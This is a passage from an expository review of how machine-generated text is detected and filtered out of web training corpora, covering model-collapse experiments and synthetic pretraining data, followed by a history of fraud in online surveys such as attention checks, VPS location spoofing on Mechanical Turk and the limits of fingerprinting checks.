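| Of these, left in | 90 | 56 |
| Human pages | 672 | 798 |
| Of these, removed | 30 | 227 |
| Machine-generated or edited share of what remains | 12% | 9% |

For the English-only pages, the filter removes nearly three quarters of the model text, along with 30 human pages. That might be an acceptable trade-off, but 12% of the remaining pages still contain model text. For the bilingual pages, the filter removes more human pages than machine-generated ones. Better sensitivity would not fix this, because even a detector that caught all 202 machine-generated pages would still remove 227 human pages.

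These figures hold only if the estimated prevalences are exact and false-positive rates have not changed since 2021. They are also based on one sensitivity for both groups and for both generated and edited text, although detectors usually miss more edited text. The 72.5% sensitivity is the most doubtful number. It comes from benchmarks made largely with models from 2023, and the model fitted by Visokay and colleagues implies a much higher sensitivity on English web pages, roughly 93% in recent crawls. At 93%, the filter would miss about 23 of the 328 pages, and these would make up between 3% and 4% of what remains.

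The outlook is worse in other languages. With a prevalence of 17.0% and a sensitivity of 36.3%, the filter would catch 62 of the 170 machine-generated pages in every 1,000. Even if it removed no human-written pages, 11.5% of the remaining pages would still be machine-generated.

A developer could remove only the pages that both detectors flag. In the control crawls, this would have cut false positives to 0.3% of pages with English text. But it would leave most of the recent model-generated text in the corpus, because Binoculars now flags few of the pages that Pangram flags.

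Judging whole sites works better for sites that a model wrote almost entirely. In He and Govindan's tests, using one page per site missed about 15% of such sites, while using 15 pages missed about 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human sites. This supports the theory that evidence accumulates across pages from one source, at least for models that Binoculars can detect. However, fewer than a tenth of the sites they first sampled had 15 usable pages, so a developer would need another method for the rest. A developer also can't assume that people wrote the text on an old site, because 68% of the sites dominated by model text in Bing's results already had an archived page before 2023. Some had changed hands. For example, the former address of a non-profit centre for government studies later hosted generic blog posts on weather, tattoos and other subjects.

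A more accurate commercial detector would help, but it would cost far more. He and Govindan spent about $300 to classify 100,000 sites with Binoculars and estimate that Pangram would have charged more than $100,000. At those rates, scoring the 9.7 billion web documents in Olmo 3's pool would cost about $2 million with Binoculars and more than $600 million with Pangram. A large customer would presumably pay less, and could score only the sources most likely to contain model text.

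An auditor doesn't face most of these problems. In the English-only example the detector flags 268 of the 1,000 pages, and the correction formula gives

$$\frac{0.268-0.045}{0.725-0.045}=32.8\%,$$

which is exactly the true share, even though the auditor doesn't know which flags are wrong. A larger sample makes the auditor's estimate more precise, but a filter with the same detector would still leave model text on 12% of the pages it keeps, however many pages it processed.

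## Experiments on filtering and on the models trained afterwards

A filter that leaves model text on 12% of the pages it keeps could still be good enough if the remaining model text does little harm to the next model, or a waste of effort if even the text it removes would have done little harm. The evidence comes mostly from small training experiments, and their results depend heavily on how researchers generated the model text and how much human text they kept alongside it.

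### What standard pipelines keep

The standard pipelines contain no test for machine-generated text, so they remove it only when it breaks some other rule. Dolma, C4 and FineWeb rely mainly on rules about the form of a text, and DCLM adds a classifier that scores its quality. Nemotron-CC even contains model text by design, since its developers had a model rephrase two trillion tokens, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*

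*Anti-AI in the Wild* compares how often Poison Fountain's deliberately spoiled text and real text survive filtering. The researchers ran 968 of the service's texts, along with real text, offline through their own reproductions of three pipelines. The table shows the percentage of each that survived.

| Text | DCLM | FineWeb | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 0.1 | 13.0 | 50.8 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 0.2 | 8.7 | 15.3 |
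| Real technical documentation | 0.2 | 0.3 | 55.3 |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 1.2 | 84.8 | 79.6 |

DCLM's pipeline kept almost none of the spoiled text and almost none of the ordinary pages. FineWeb's and C4's pipelines kept a larger share of the spoiled text than of the ordinary pages, but only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English before filtering. If nearly all the ordinary pages they kept were in English, FineWeb's pipeline kept about 31% of the English pages and C4's kept about 54%. By that comparison, C4's pipeline kept the spoiled text at about the same rate as other English pages, and FineWeb's kept it at a somewhat lower rate.

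Three annotators checked 158 of the texts and found invented facts, broken logic or similar defects in 69.6% of them, but neither pipeline rejected texts because of these errors. Most of the rejections came from a single formatting rule, which rejected real technical documentation even more often. Quality classifiers didn't help either. FineWeb's classifier for educational pages gave the spoiled text an average score of 1.21, against 1.14 for pages in FineWeb. DCLM's classifier put 42.6% of the spoiled text above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of English pages from the raw crawl. Poison Fountain's text is mostly in the style of technical documentation, which these classifiers probably score highly.

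The results for code were similar. The filtering pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub.

Poison Fountain is not a typical source of model text, and its output may not come from a chatbot, so ordinary chatbot articles could have quite different survival rates. But the comparison shows that fluent text full of mistakes can pass as good training data. Some generated text has already reached a released corpus. In two of the crawls behind FineWeb, Common Crawl captured 36 pages from a site that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text, and one of those pages is in FineWeb.

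### Scoring a corpus before training

A developer could measure whole collections instead of judging single pages. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score based on three statistics: lexical diversity (the number of different words relative to the length of the text), how steeply the frequency of word sequences falls from the most common to the rarest, and how much a text's predictability varies across three small language models. Model-generated text should have less diversity, a steeper fall and less variation.

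The score is the Mahalanobis distance between the collection and a reference sample of human text from before chatbots:

$$s=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

Here $x$ holds the collection's three statistics, $\mu$ holds their averages in the reference sample, and $\Sigma$ holds their variances and covariances. Suppose two of the statistics are each two standard deviations from average. If they are uncorrelated, the distance is 2.83. If they normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, two deviations in the same direction are partly the same evidence, so the distance is only 2.11. Deviations in opposite directions would be much more unusual, so the distance would be 6.32. The formula doesn't account for whether a deviation is in the direction expected of model text, so a collection of human text with an unusually rich vocabulary could also get a high score.

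Myakala and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade the score, which is reasonable for most web text but not for paid annotation. In very small tests, they built 36 collections of 20 documents from a few clean sentences and six repetitive templates, then checked whether the score rose with the share of template text. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Lexical diversity, one of the three statistics combined in the score, did better alone, at 0.97. They attribute this to the crude templates, whose small vocabulary is easy to detect. The other two statistics might be needed to detect a good chatbot's text, but they have not yet shown this.

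They also tested whether removing contaminated text helps the model trained on the rest. They mixed eight invented facts into a small clean collection, added enough generated text to make up 70% of the total, and fine-tuned a small model on it. The model learned all eight facts when the contamination came from templates and seven when it came from a language model. Removing up to 60% of the material, highest scores first, did not change these counts. Removing 75% also removed some of the facts, and the model learned only six with template contamination and five with language-model contamination.

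Accuracy had not fallen, so the filter had no loss to repair. Myakala and colleagues attribute this to their experiment's design, in which the model trained long enough to memorise the facts however much other text surrounded them. Contamination could therefore still be harmful, but the experiment shows that a developer who overestimates the share of model-generated text, and sets the filter accordingly, will remove human text that the model needs.

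The score also takes a lot of computing time. Running the three small models over a billion tokens took the equivalent of 155 to 294 days on one processor core, and Olmo 3's training mix has almost 6 trillion tokens. Graphics processors would be much faster, but Myakala and colleagues had none to test.

### Training on a predecessor's output

The fear that model text damages later models comes largely from work on model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term for a process in which each generation of models learns from text that earlier generations produced. The models first lose rare content, and eventually their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original text.

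Rare content can disappear by chance alone. Suppose a model generates a million sentences as the next model's training data, and one kind of sentence has a probability of one in a million. The chance that none appears is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 37\%.$$

A model trained only on those sentences would never produce that kind, and neither would its successors. Models also make their own errors, which later generations copy and add to.

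Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. They then had it continue each passage of the training text, fine-tuned the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original articles, later models' perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original articles at each generation, it worsened only slightly.

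They made the damage worse by generating the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling one at random. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, repeated the process with other generation methods. They fine-tuned two small open models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million), on Wikipedia text and then on nine successive generations of model output. The table shows perplexity on human-written test articles, where lower is better.

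| Training text | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 29.3 | 13.4 |
| Ninth generation, beam search | 78.1 | 88.9 |
| Ninth generation, top-k sampling | 48.4 | 19.0 |
| Ninth generation, sampling at a slightly reduced temperature | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Ninth generation, pure sampling | 58.6 | 14.8 |

Top-k sampling picks among the 50 most probable tokens, and a reduced temperature favours probable tokens more mildly. Pure sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged. With pure sampling, SmolLM2 lost only 1.4 points after nine generations of training without any human continuations. GPT-2 lost 29 points with the same method, so no single method is safe for every model. Drayson and colleagues consider the collapse under beam search unrealistic because people rarely use that method for open-ended writing.

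### Keeping the human text

The more basic objection is that real developers keep their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse doesn't occur when each generation's output is added to the existing human and model text instead of replacing it.

A simple estimate shows why. Suppose that each "model" is just an estimate of an average, based on equally large batches of data, and that the first batch is real. Each later batch comes from the current estimate, with random error. If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after 100 generations the expected squared error is 100 times what it was after the first. If the batches accumulate, the $n$th batch is only one of $n$, so its error enters the overall average divided by $n$. The expected squared error, relative to the first generation's, is then

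$$1+\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2},$$

which never exceeds 1.65. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis, reaches a compatible result for similarly simple models. Collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the modeller retains the old data.

In this example, the estimate from the accumulated data still has up to 65% more squared error than the estimate from the first real batch alone. The same can happen with generative models. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on accumulated synthetic data perform worse than a model trained only on real data. Keeping the human text therefore prevents a runaway decline, but a developer may still benefit from removing the model text, at least if little human text is lost with it.

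The web is closer to accumulation than to replacement, because old pages remain in the archives and people continue to write new ones. A developer who trained only on recent crawls to keep a model up to date would move some way towards replacement.

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) models the feedback loop as a game. An opponent secretly picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection. The opponent then reveals valid strings one at a time, and a generator answers each with a string of its own. The generator wins if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid and new. In the replay version, the opponent may also present the generator's earlier outputs as examples, including the invalid ones.

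If the generator ignores every example it has already produced, it can lose real evidence, much as a filter loses pages written by people. Some of its outputs are valid, and the opponent can hold back a valid string until the generator has produced it.

Whether replay matters depends on how strictly the rules define success:

- If a fixed number of examples must be enough for every language in the collection, replay makes no difference, even to the number required.
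- If the number may depend on the language, replay can defeat every generator on some collections that would otherwise be manageable.
- If the generator only has to succeed eventually, replay does no harm for any collection that can be listed one by one, but it can for larger collections.
- If the generator must name a whole language that contains only valid strings, replay can defeat it even when the collection is finite.

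The last case is the closest to releasing a model, because anyone can then generate any text that the model classifies as valid. But Racca and colleagues assume an opponent who chooses the worst possible examples, and the web generally has no such opponent. Also, to win the game, a generator only has to produce valid new strings, which it could do after losing most of a language's variety. A win therefore doesn't rule out collapse in the sense that Shumailov and colleagues described.

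### Languages with little text

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that communities with little text online face the greatest risk from a loss of rare content. Generated pages can outnumber human-written ones more easily in a small language, and its words and expressions are already rare in a multilingual corpus. Its speakers also have less money to collect new text, so they are more likely to use synthetic data instead.

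Jarvis and colleagues draw on a theoretical model of how test loss falls as data increase to estimate the harm from contamination. In this model, cutting the loss tenfold takes ten times as much data if all the data are human-written, but a hundred times as much if 10% are synthetic. They concede that the model may be pessimistic, and their paper makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment.

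Filtering may not protect these languages. Jarvis and colleagues warn that a detector may delete authentic but uncommon usage and keep generated text written in a more standard style. The largest web audit lends this some support, since its open detector caught only about a third of generated text in languages other than English. The same audit estimated a lower share of model text on pages without English than on English-only pages, but that is an average, and the share could be much higher in particular languages.

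### Resampling by detector score

Drayson and colleagues tested whether a detector can protect models trained later. They assumed that a developer has an unlabeled pool of human and model text. They sampled a new training set from this pool, giving texts with low detector scores a higher chance of selection, rather than deleting everything above a threshold.

Their detector was a version of ModernBERT, a small model for classifying text. They trained it on MAGE, a collection of human text from ten domains and output from 27 language models. It gives each text a score $q$ between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that looks machine-generated. A text's chance of selection is proportional to

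$$(1-q)^b.$$

They calculated the exponent $b$ from the detector's best threshold, 0.867, and got about 7.5. With an exponent this high, the method is close to deleting high-scoring texts. A text with a score of 0.1 is about 84 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0.5, and a text with a score of 0.9 has practically no chance of being drawn. They drew one and a half times as many texts as the pool held and allowed each text to appear up to ten times.

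The human text was again Wikipedia. Drayson and colleagues cut the articles into blocks of 512 tokens and trained models to continue the first half of each block. At every generation, they started from the original pretrained model, fine-tuned it for one pass over the training set and used it to write new second halves.

In one set of runs, the pool was one third human text, one third output from the latest model and one third output from earlier ones. The table shows perplexity on human-written test articles after nine generations.

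| Model and method of generation | Human text only, before the first generation | Ninth generation, whole pool | Ninth generation, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, top-k | 29.2 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-2, pure sampling | 29.3 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| SmolLM2, top-k | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| SmolLM2, reduced temperature | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.6 |

Resampling undid between 56% and 88% of the damage, but the damage was already small because the pool contained human text. In these experiments, keeping human text helped far more than detecting model text. GPT-2 with pure sampling had reached a perplexity of 58.6 when trained only on model output. Making a third of the pool human text lowered this to 31.8, and using the detector lowered it further to 29.7.

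Other measures of quality gave mixed results. With SmolLM2 at a reduced temperature, resampling made the output 11% to 20% more diverse in all three mixtures that Drayson and colleagues tried, but in two of them a standard measure of similarity to human text fell by more than 10%.

When the pool was half human, the resampled models even did better than models trained on only the human half, which is what a perfect filter would keep. Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen synthetic text has some value. But the comparison may not be fair, because as they describe the method, the resampled set held three times as many examples as the human half, counting repeats, so the resampled models trained for longer.

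Drayson and colleagues' detector was good but not exceptional, with an AUROC of 0.986 and an accuracy of 94.8% on texts like those it had learned from. On four new domains, with GPT-4 as an unfamiliar generator, the figures fell to 0.943 and 86.1%. The researchers compared this detector only with a perfect one and with no detector, so we don't know how much worse it could get before resampling stopped helping. The task was also easier than cleaning a crawl, which requires telling current chatbots' prose from that of millions of different writers. All the human text in the experiments came from well-edited Wikipedia articles, and both generators were small models whose output drifts further from human text with each generation.

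These experiments also differ from pretraining because they fine-tuned models that had already learned from a large corpus, so the contaminated text only adjusted them. Drayson and colleagues cite evidence that larger models collapse more severely, which would make filtering more valuable as models grow, but they tested no model larger than SmolLM2.

### Marking text instead of removing it

Deleting or downweighting a page makes less sense when a person wrote most of it. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how passages of model text inside human text affect training. Each token affects training in two ways, because the model learns to predict it and then learns to use it as context for predicting what follows.

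In one experiment, researchers replaced some 32-token stretches of human web text with either a small model's continuation or random tokens, leaving the text after each stretch unchanged. They then trained models in which the replaced tokens served only as prediction targets or only as context. The generated text did less damage than random tokens when used as a prediction target, but more when used as context. A likely reason is that a model can learn to disregard nonsense, whereas a fluent passage that doesn't fit the next sentence is misleading.

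Yuan and colleagues also tried to repair the damage from single misplaced tokens whose positions they knew exactly. Excluding those tokens from the model's prediction targets repaired none of it. Leaving them in and marking them as unreliable repaired about 40%. A developer could perhaps mark passages that a detector flags in a similar way, and so keep the human text around them.

That would require a detector that can locate the generated passages, which current ones do poorly. The experiment also probably overstates the harm from real pages, because its human text was not written to follow the generated passage before it. Someone who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an article usually makes the next paragraph follow from it.

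### Training without a filter

Some evidence suggests that developers with enough computing power should not filter at all. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared models trained on random samples of Common Crawl with models trained on the parts of those samples that various filters kept. The main sample had 670 million tokens. A filter for English kept 28.2% of it, the RefinedWeb rules kept 13%, and DCLM's full pipeline kept 2.1%. The other two filters removed repetitive pages and pages without common English words.

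They trained models with 15 million to a billion parameters on this sample, repeating the text many times when that helped. The smallest models did better with most of the filters. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually predicted text from three collections, two of filtered web text and one synthetic, better than models trained on any of the five filtered versions. The large models could apparently learn something useful from the pages the filters removed without being harmed much by the rubbish.

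They then deliberately added meaningless text to the training data. Documents of random letters did little lasting harm to large models. Real web pages with their words in random order even helped the 330-million-parameter model, presumably because related words still appeared together. Only the largest amount, eight times the size of the original sample, had not yet improved the model when training ended.

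Training on unfiltered text works better only with enough computing power, and larger samples need more of it. A billion-parameter model did better without the RefinedWeb filtering rules after about one pass over the text with a 670-million-token sample, but needed about ten passes with a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues project that the unfiltered version of a 240-trillion-token crawl would give better results than the filtered one at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs, so filtering makes sense for now.

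The data all date from before 2023, which is the more serious limitation for machine-generated text. The crawl contained hardly any chatbot text, and none of the five filters was designed to find it. Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether a growing share of such text will be harmful.

Their explanation gives some reason for concern. They suggest that a large model can handle bad data in parts of the network that don't interfere with what it learns from good data. They prove that this works in a simplified mathematical setting when the inputs from different sources don't overlap and the model has enough capacity. Random letters and shuffled words are easy to recognise within a few tokens, but the model trained on shuffled pages lost its advantage when predicting the first word of a document, because nothing had yet shown whether the document was shuffled.

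Chatbot prose is much harder to separate from human prose in this way. This matters only if chatbot prose is less accurate or less varied. Mohri and colleagues expect harm from text that resembles good writing but is wrong. A model trained on many pages that say the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that claim. The researchers found little such false material in the old crawl. In a small check of pages related to exam questions on four subjects, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one. Nobody can assume the same ratio for generated pages, and Poison Fountain's text shows that existing pipelines wouldn't necessarily correct a worse one.

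### Synthetic text by choice

Model-generated text can clearly improve a model when the developer chooses it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports experiments in which a small model rewrote web pages that a classifier had rated as highly educational. The researchers then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens. The table shows the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks.

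| Rewritten as | Half rewritten text, half original pages | Rewritten text only |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.31 | 15.20 |
| Tables with a question | 14.83 | 13.74 |
| Lists of questions and answers | 14.45 | 13.12 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 | 12.32 |

Models trained on the original pages alone scored 11.82, and those trained on DCLM, the best web corpus in the comparison, scored 13.77. Mixing human and rewritten text always gave higher scores than using rewritten text alone, which fits the finding that human text protects against collapse. In a separate test of different proportions, scores peaked when 60% to 80% of the tokens were synthetic, far above the share of model text that any audit of whole crawls has found.

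Even when the small model simply continued each page in the same style, the half-and-half mixture scored 13.73, about two points more than the original pages alone. Of the text generated in the study, these continuations are the most like ordinary generated text on the web, so the result is evidence against the idea that all such text harms the models trained on it.

This result is not strong evidence about unlabelled text, however, because every synthetic document started from a page that a classifier had already chosen for its educational value. When the researchers used low-rated pages both as the source for tutorials and as the other half of the mixture, the score was only 9.63. Web publishers often choose topics and prompts to attract search traffic, and a developer can't see what a generated page was based on. Hundreds of sites might also carry the same model text, with slight changes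 in wording that deduplication misses.

The benchmarks also favour some of these formats, because many of them test factual questions or reading comprehension, and text in question-and-answer form is good training for that. On two tests of common sense, models trained on the rewritten formats scored lower than models trained on DCLM. The average score does not show this loss, which would be expected if model text lacks some of the variety of human writing.

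Variety seems to matter for synthetic text too. Qwen 3, one of the models that rewrote pages as maths problems, followed the instructions very consistently, and 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began the same way. SmolLM2 followed them less reliably and left many solutions incomplete, but its 10,000 outputs had 1,897 different openings, and models trained on its text scored higher. More rigid formatting correlated only weakly with lower benchmark scores (−0.29), so other differences between the generators must also have mattered. A developer who notices such repetition in synthetic data can change the generator or the prompt, but the generated text in a crawl comes from whichever chatbots the publishers used.

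## Online survey fraud before chatbots

Unlike most web publishers, paid survey participants have a reason to evade detection. Researchers tried several kinds of checks between 2009 and 2022, and most became less useful as participants adapted.

### The first attention checks

Some participants answer surveys without reading them. *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) describes a trick question placed among ordinary ones to find these people. The question appeared to ask about sports, but the instructions told participants to ignore the options and click on the title instead. Of 213 participants at New York University, 46% failed.

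The researchers also tested whether participants who failed the check gave worse answers elsewhere. They asked all participants how much they would pay for a soda on a hot beach. Half read that it came from a fancy resort and half that it came from a run-down grocery store. People normally offer more at the resort. Participants who passed the check offered $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the store. Those who failed showed no significant difference, and their answers had more than seven times the variance. The usual difference did not appear in the sample as a whole.

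In a second experiment, Oppenheimer and colleagues put the check first and made people repeat it until they passed. Of 144 participants, 50 failed at first, and 35 of those passed on the second try. Afterwards, those who had first failed offered $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store, much like everyone else. They had been careless rather than dishonest, so deleting them would have meant losing usable participants.

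These students had little reason to study the check. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, saw such checks repeatedly, and some researchers paid only those who passed. In 2013 and 2014, psychologists gave three attention checks to university students and to workers who had completed at least 100 tasks with an approval rating of 95% or more.

| Check | Workers who passed | Students who passed |
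|---|---|---|
| Version of the sports question | 95% | 39% |
| New question in the same format | 96% | 26% |
| New question in a different format | 25.5% | 2.2% |

The first two checks hid the real instruction in a long block of text and asked for a typed phrase. In the third, a short introduction told participants to tick the first two options in a list of political parties. Workers passed the third check much less often, which suggests that recognising the format had helped them pass the first two. But the third check was also harder, since hardly any students passed it. Workers also seem to have learned to read carefully, because in the soda experiment, which doesn't look like an attention check, the wording affected them more than it affected the students.

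Researchers often reuse attention checks and seldom update them, so participants can learn to pass them without giving good answers to the other questions. In *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022) list this among the reasons that older safeguards no longer ensure good data.

### The 2018 alarm on Mechanical Turk

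In the summer of 2018, researchers who used Mechanical Turk began to report inconsistent answers, nonsense in text boxes and odd results from well-established experiments. Many suspected bots, and the story reached New Scientist and Wired, according to The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018).

Dennis, Goodson and Pearson (2018), in *Online Worker Fraud and Evolving Threats to the Integrity of MTurk Data*, traced the bad responses to people hiding their location. Many of the responses came from different network addresses with identical map coordinates. According to the University of Kentucky's *MTurk research UK's Gatton College faculty making waves*, the researchers looked up the internet providers and found "Joe's Data Center" and "ColoCrossing", both server farms, where they had expected familiar names such as Verizon or AT&T.

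A server farm rents out virtual private servers, which share a large machine but each work like a separate computer. Someone in Venezuela or India can open a survey through a server in the United States. The survey records the server's American IP address, so the person gets past a rule that admits only Americans. Everyone who rents from the same farm may appear to be in the same place. One person can also rent several servers and look like several participants.

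Repeated coordinates are not proof of fraud. CloudResearch's *After the Bot Scare* linked about sixty suspicious locations to server farms but also warned that two honest workers in the same city can easily share coordinates. CloudResearch had a commercial interest in the problem because it helps researchers recruit participants.

The written answers provided separate evidence. Some respondents gave their city and state as "Texas, Texas", or answered a question about the survey's main task with "NICE". *Quality control questions on Amazon’s Mechanical Turk (MTurk)* describes another test, which asks people to name a pictured object whose name varies by country, such as an eggplant. In 2018, just over half of the respondents on virtual private servers called the eggplant a "brinjal", which is the usual word in Indian English and an answer a simple bot would be unlikely to give.

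### How much of the data was affected

One research team reexamined 37 of its own Mechanical Turk studies since 2013, with 24,610 respondents. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents had a foreign address or used a virtual private server. The share was already above 15% in April 2015, so the problem began at least three years before it caused alarm.

The same team ran a new survey in August 2018 with five quality checks. These included whether people's stated age matched their year of birth and whether they named a real city.

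| Network address | Respondents | Failed at least one quality check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American address | 471 | 13 (2.8%) |
| Virtual private server | 71 | 17 (23.9%) |
| Foreign address, not hidden | 25 | 8 (32.0%) |
| Uncertain | 9 | 1 (11%) |

Excluding everyone with a server or foreign address would have removed 25 of the 39 people who failed a check, along with 71 who passed all five. Many of the 71 were presumably outside the United States and so ineligible, but some may have been Americans who were travelling or hid their address for privacy.

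Bad respondents also made experimental effects look smaller. If a share $m$ of the sample responds to a treatment only $r$ times as strongly as everyone else, the measured effect shrinks to

$$(1-m)+mr$$

of its true size. In the August survey, $m$ was 0.167 and $r$ was about 0.28, which gives 0.88. The measured figure was 0.87. Ryan (2020), in *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, puts the loss at perhaps 10% to 30%, based on two teams' investigations. A researcher could offset a loss of that size with a larger sample if the bad answers were only noise, but they are not always only noise.

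In a second survey, in September 2018, a higher share of respondents had suspect addresses (26% of 1,440). Other estimates vary even more, partly because they measure different things. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* cites a survey whose researchers classified 94.5% of 271 responses as fraudulent but thought that only about 16% could have come from bots. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers*, object to another widely quoted figure, that only 2.6% of Mechanical Turk data are valid, because it came from a single study and readers applied it to the whole platform.

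Researchers soon had free tools that looked up each respondent's network address and blocked anyone on a known server. Dennis and colleagues expected fraudulent workers to get around such tools, because network addresses were never meant to identify individuals. By 2022, Hauser and colleagues considered location-based tools easy to evade.

### What each trace can catch

Address checks are one form of response fingerprinting. The table compares them with the other common forms.

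| Trace | What it can catch | How people evade it | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Foreign or hidden locations, repeat entries | Rent a server whose address is not yet on a blocklist | Travellers, people who hide their address for privacy, households that share a connection |
| Device | One computer taking the same survey twice | Use another device or a virtual server | People who share a computer |
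| Completion time | People who click through without reading | Wait before submitting | Fast readers and experienced participants |
| Straight-lining (choosing the same option all the way down a list) | People who don't read each item | Vary the answers | People whose honest answers are all the same |
| Duplicate or contradictory answers | Copied text, invented identities, random clicking | Keep notes and reword the text | People who mistype, misread or give a common short answer |
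| CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) | Simple scripts | Have a person solve it | Some people with poor eyesight |

Most of these evasions are free and take little time. A virtual server costs a little money, but one server can be used for many surveys.

A minimum completion time can also miss the people trying hardest to deceive. In the August 2018 survey, respondents with ordinary American addresses spent an average of 30 seconds on four questions about politics. Those on virtual private servers spent 135 seconds, probably because they were looking up the answers, though they still got slightly fewer right. A minimum completion time would not have excluded them.

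Checking for straight-lining catches some people whom checking for contradictions misses, and vice versa. Suppose a personality test includes both "tends to be organized" and "tends to be disorganized". Someone who strongly agrees with everything fails both checks. Someone who clicks at random probably fails only the contradiction check, because their answers don't form a straight line. Someone who always picks the middle option never contradicts themselves, so only the straight-lining check would find them.

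CAPTCHAs found few bots in the 2018 surveys. In August, six respondents answered the quality questions but quit at the CAPTCHA, five of them using virtual private servers. None quit there in September. Some bots may have dropped out earlier, at the attention checks, but most of the bad data evidently came from people. A Prolific researcher quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* describes older scripted bots as very easy to identify because their answers are rubbish. In the same researcher's tests, chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures.

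Using several checks catches more cheats but also excludes more honest participants. If each of five checks wrongly flags 3% of honest participants, and the errors are independent, 14% of honest participants will fail at least one. Excluding only those who fail two or more would reduce that share to less than 1% but would let more cheats through.

Attention checks can be a very inaccurate way to screen out suspicious respondents. In the September 2018 survey, excluding everyone who failed at least one of two checks would have removed 41% of respondents with ordinary American IP addresses and kept 31% of those on virtual private servers, who were considered suspicious.

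### False claims and yes-saying

Many surveys are open only to a particular group, such as people with a certain illness or job. Participants who don't belong can earn money by claiming that they do. Wessling, Huber and Netzer warn that this can be unacceptably common on Mechanical Turk. They recommend using two surveys. The first asks about people's characteristics and pays the same whatever they answer, and the second admits only those whose earlier answers qualify them.

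This works because participants cannot tell which answer will earn them money. It may work less well for a group that researchers often look for, since an experienced participant could guess what to claim.

Another method is to ask about something that does not exist. Hays, Qureshi and colleagues (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers about two invented health conditions. *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”* examines how excluding people who claimed to have either condition affected data quality and estimates of health. The question catches people who say yes to nearly everything but misses those who say no to everything. It may also exclude an honest person who misreads the name, and a participant who suspects a trick can search for the condition before answering.

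People who say yes to everything do more damage than people who answer at random, at least to estimates of anything rare. If the true share of people with some trait is $t$, and a share $b$ of the sample says yes regardless, the survey will report

$$(1-b)t+b,$$

which is too high by $b(1-t)$. Suppose 5% of respondents to an online poll always say yes. An opinion that half the public holds would come out at 52.5%, a small error. A condition that affects 1% of the public would come out at about 6%, and most of the people reporting it would not have it. A larger sample would not help, because the errors all go in the same direction.

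The same respondents can create a correlation between two unrelated things. Suppose two rare conditions each affect 1% of people independently, so the true correlation is zero. If these respondents make up 5% of the sample and say yes to both, the measured correlation would be 0.83. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* cites evidence that low-quality respondents can also strengthen real correlations and sometimes reverse them. So a researcher cannot assume that bad data will only hide an effect.

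### Approval ratings and vetted lists

When a worker submits a task on Mechanical Turk, the researcher can approve it, or reject it and withhold payment. For years, researchers admitted only workers with an approval rating of at least 95%. This filter should work better than a check within one survey, because a worker's record covers many surveys.

Researchers rarely reject submissions. According to Hauser and colleagues, researchers using CloudResearch rejected 0.5% of 40 million submissions, and 49% of them had never rejected one. Ethics boards often forbid researchers to withhold pay, and a researcher who rejects work may be punishing an honest person.

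Because researchers reject so few submissions, a worker's approval rating is a weak measure of quality. Hauser and colleagues put the most common rate of poor-quality responses at 8% to 12%. If 10% of submissions are poor and researchers reject only poor ones, they still reject just one poor submission in 20. At that rate, a worker who submitted only poor work would have an approval rating of about 95%, just enough to meet the usual minimum.

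CloudResearch built its own list instead. Researchers can exclude a worker from their future studies without withholding pay, and the company looks for workers whom several researchers have excluded. It also tests workers with questions from a large library, so that they don't see the same ones twice. It checks for foreign locations, repeated devices and tools that fill in answers automatically. By 2022 it had approved about 100,000 workers and blocked about 65,000.

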